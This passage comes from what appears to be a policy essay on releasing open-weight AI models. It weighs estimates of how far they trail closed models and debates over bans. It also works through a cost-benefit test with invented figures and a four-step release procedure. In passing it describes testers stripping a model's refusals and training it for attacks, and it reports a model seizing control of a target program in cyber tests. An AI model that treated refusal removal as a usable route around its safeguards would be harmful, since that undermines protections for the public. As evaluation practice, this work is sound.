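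That runway may be getting shorter. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. AISI's July 2026 estimate for cyber was 4 to 7 months. The two estimates measure different things, but a government that planned on two years would now be taking a large risk. If the leading open-weight developer delayed its next release by 6 months and nobody else published first, the runway for cyber would grow to between 10 and 13 months.

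*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against pushing for a ban yet. It predicts that AI will make attacks somewhat more effective before making them vastly more effective, so a small disaster will come first and governments will then act. It notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. But it acknowledges that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast. NTIA's analysis also exposes a weakness in this argument, because a ban passed after the first attack could stop later releases, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

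American policy has moved in different directions since NTIA's report. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the July letter, and the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's answers). Amodei refers to reports that some officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He objects that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He also writes that the administration had moved towards testing models before release.

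The Department of Energy promotes open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to go further and commit tens of billions of dollars to American open-weight models that meet set performance and safety standards. The government would pay only on delivery. Hedlin argues that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that an American withdrawal would leave the world with more dangerous ones.

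Hedlin's argument gives developers a reason to publish safer models, since legitimate users and hosting companies might choose them over less safe ones. Publishing them gives less protection against a determined attacker, who will choose the most useful model available, because the unsafe models will still be online.

### A worked test of gross disproportion

The gross-disproportion test can bring these arguments together. All the figures in this example are invented.

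A developer has an open-weight model that is ready for release. Waiting six months would cost its users $200 million in lost benefits. During that time, software companies would repair flaws and outside testers would look for dangerous abilities. As a result, the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe costing $100 billion would fall from 0.3% to 0.2%. The benefit of the delay is the reduction in expected harm:

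(0.003 − 0.002) × $100 billion = $100 million.

The delay costs $200 million and saves $100 million, so it fails a plain cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of three, however, the developer must still delay, because it may refuse only if the cost exceeds $300 million.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes disproportion factors from 1 upwards, depending on the size and frequency of the harm. HSE also lists rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station:

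| Who bears the risk | Factor |
|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 |
| Members of the public, low risk | 2 |
| Members of the public, high risk | 10 |

These are only starting points. According to a 2025 document from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider.

The factor of three in the example is therefore within the range regulators have used. In the nuclear guidance, however, it applies to workers, and AI misuse mainly threatens the public. The lower factor for the public, two, would still require the delay, but only just, because the cost is exactly twice the benefit. With a factor of ten, the developer could refuse only if the delay cost more than $1 billion. Any one person's risk from the model might be low, but a single event could harm a great many people, and HSE tells inspectors to consider both. An assessor should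 therefore show the result for several factors.

The answer also depends on what other developers do and on how the delay affects defenders.

| Situation | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Ratio | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | $200 million | $100 million | 2 | Publish | Delay | Delay |
| The delay also weakens defenders | $200 million | $50 million | 4 | Publish | Publish | Delay |
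| A rival publishes first | $100 million | $25 million | 4 | Publish | Publish | Delay |
| A rival publishes first and almost all attackers switch | $100 million | $5 million | 20 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Permanent closure | $2 billion | $300 million | 6.7 | Publish | Publish | Keep closed |

#### If the delay weakens defenders

Suppose that without the model, security teams would miss some attacks, causing $50 million of extra expected harm. Waiting causes this harm, so the assessor should subtract it from the harm that the delay prevents. The ratio is then $200 million in costs to $50 million in harm prevented, or 4, and the developer may publish. If the assessor instead added the $50 million to the cost of the delay, the ratio would be 250 to 100, or 2.5, and a factor of three would still require the delay. Under this test, a dollar of lost security counts for more than a dollar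 of lost convenience, which gives an open-weight developer good reason to produce evidence about defenders.

#### If a rival publishes first

When a rival has published an equally capable model, many attackers can use that one, so the delay prevents less harm. Many legitimate users can switch to it too, so they lose less from the delay. If both amounts fell by the same share, the ratio of loss to harm prevented would stay at 2, and a factor of three would still require the delay. In the table, the harm prevented falls by three-quarters while the loss falls by only half, so the ratio rises to 4 and the delay is no longer required.

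Attackers may well switch to a rival's model more readily than legitimate users. If the United States banned companies from using Chinese models, for example, an American hospital could not replace a delayed American model with a Chinese one, but a criminal would ignore the ban. A developer that relies on a rival's release should therefore show how much attackers and its own users would each gain from the rival's model.

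#### If the developer never publishes

The example assumes that permanent closure costs users $200 million every six months for five years and removes the whole 0.3% risk. A factor of three then requires the six-month delay but not permanent closure. This fits Seger and colleagues' view that some models are too risky to publish at first but may become safe later.

#### How much the numbers can settle

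Nobody can measure a fall in risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. An assessor can instead work out the smallest reduction that would justify the delay, which is

*C* / (*k* × *H*),

where *C* is the cost of the delay, *k* the disproportion factor and *H* the harm from a catastrophe. With a factor of three, the delay has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.067 percentage points, or 1 in 1,500. With a factor of ten, it's 1 in 5,000. The developer and its critics can then argue about whether six months of repairs and testing would plausibly prevent one catastrophe in every 1,500 such releases. That is still a matter of judgement, but it is easier to discuss than whether open release is good or bad.

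The example is also generous to the developer because it counts the $200 million, which is mostly a loss to other people, whereas *Edwards* concerned the mine owner's own sacrifice. An assessor who ignored users' losses would find almost any delay reasonable, so counting those losses is fairer. For the same reason, the developer should count only benefits that users would lose. If users can access the model through an API while they wait, they lose much less from the delay.

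### A decision procedure

An assessor can judge a release in four steps, done separately for biology and cyber. A model that passes any step can skip the rest.

1. **Measure the model's capability after tampering.** Skilled testers remove the refusals and train the model for dangerous tasks. If it stays below the level at which closed developers add special safeguards, with a margin for better tools later, publishing the weights is not a shortfall.
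2. **Credit the equivalents that survive release.** These might include filtered training data or the removal of a dangerous ability. If together they reduce the risk by about as much as a good closed developer's safeguards, the developer may publish.
3. **Estimate the marginal risk.** The assessor compares the tampered model with the most dangerous model that attackers can already get, in the same field and at similar cost. If the release adds very little, withholding the weights would achieve very little. A developer that would be the first to publish the capability can't pass at this step.
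4. **Weigh the forgone benefits.** The developer compares the remaining risk with what people would lose under each alternative, starting with the least restrictive, such as a short delay or access for vetted users. It may publish immediately only if even that alternative would be grossly disproportionate. Otherwise it adopts the most protective one whose cost is not.

At the fourth step, a control outside the model may sometimes reduce the risk with fewer drawbacks. In an illustrative template, NTIA describes a case in which someone with a specialised master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help and buy the materials without legal restrictions. NTIA suggests that the government consider restricting either the weights or the materials. A developer can count such a control only if it already exists, because the developer can't recall the model if the government never acts.

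The procedure gives different results for different models. OpenAI's gpt-oss passes at the first step because, according to OpenAI's own evidence, it stayed below the High threshold after tampering. GLM-5.3 fails that step for cyber if Anthropic's results are right. It also fails the second step, because its refusals are easy to remove and nobody has shown that filtering works well against cyberattacks. It probably fails the third step too, since in Anthropic's private tests it sometimes took full control of the target program, which two other leading open-weight models never did.

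Z.ai therefore has to show that waiting longer than two weeks would have been grossly disproportionate. Until it does, an assessor can reasonably conclude that the release fell below the benchmark on cybersecurity. Most of the evidence comes from a competitor, so independent testers should repeat the tampering tests before anyone treats that conclusion as final.

A developer that published a similar model after GLM-5.3 could more easily pass at the third step. Mistral might argue this about Mistral Large 4, but it would need tests of how well the model attacks software.

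Developers currently apply tests like these mostly to themselves. Özcan and colleagues favour tiers of access and suggest that some weights might in future go only to verified users, for approved purposes. Seger and colleagues want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to write shared release standards together, and governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thinks China may agree in the case of biological weapons because preventing them is in its interest too.
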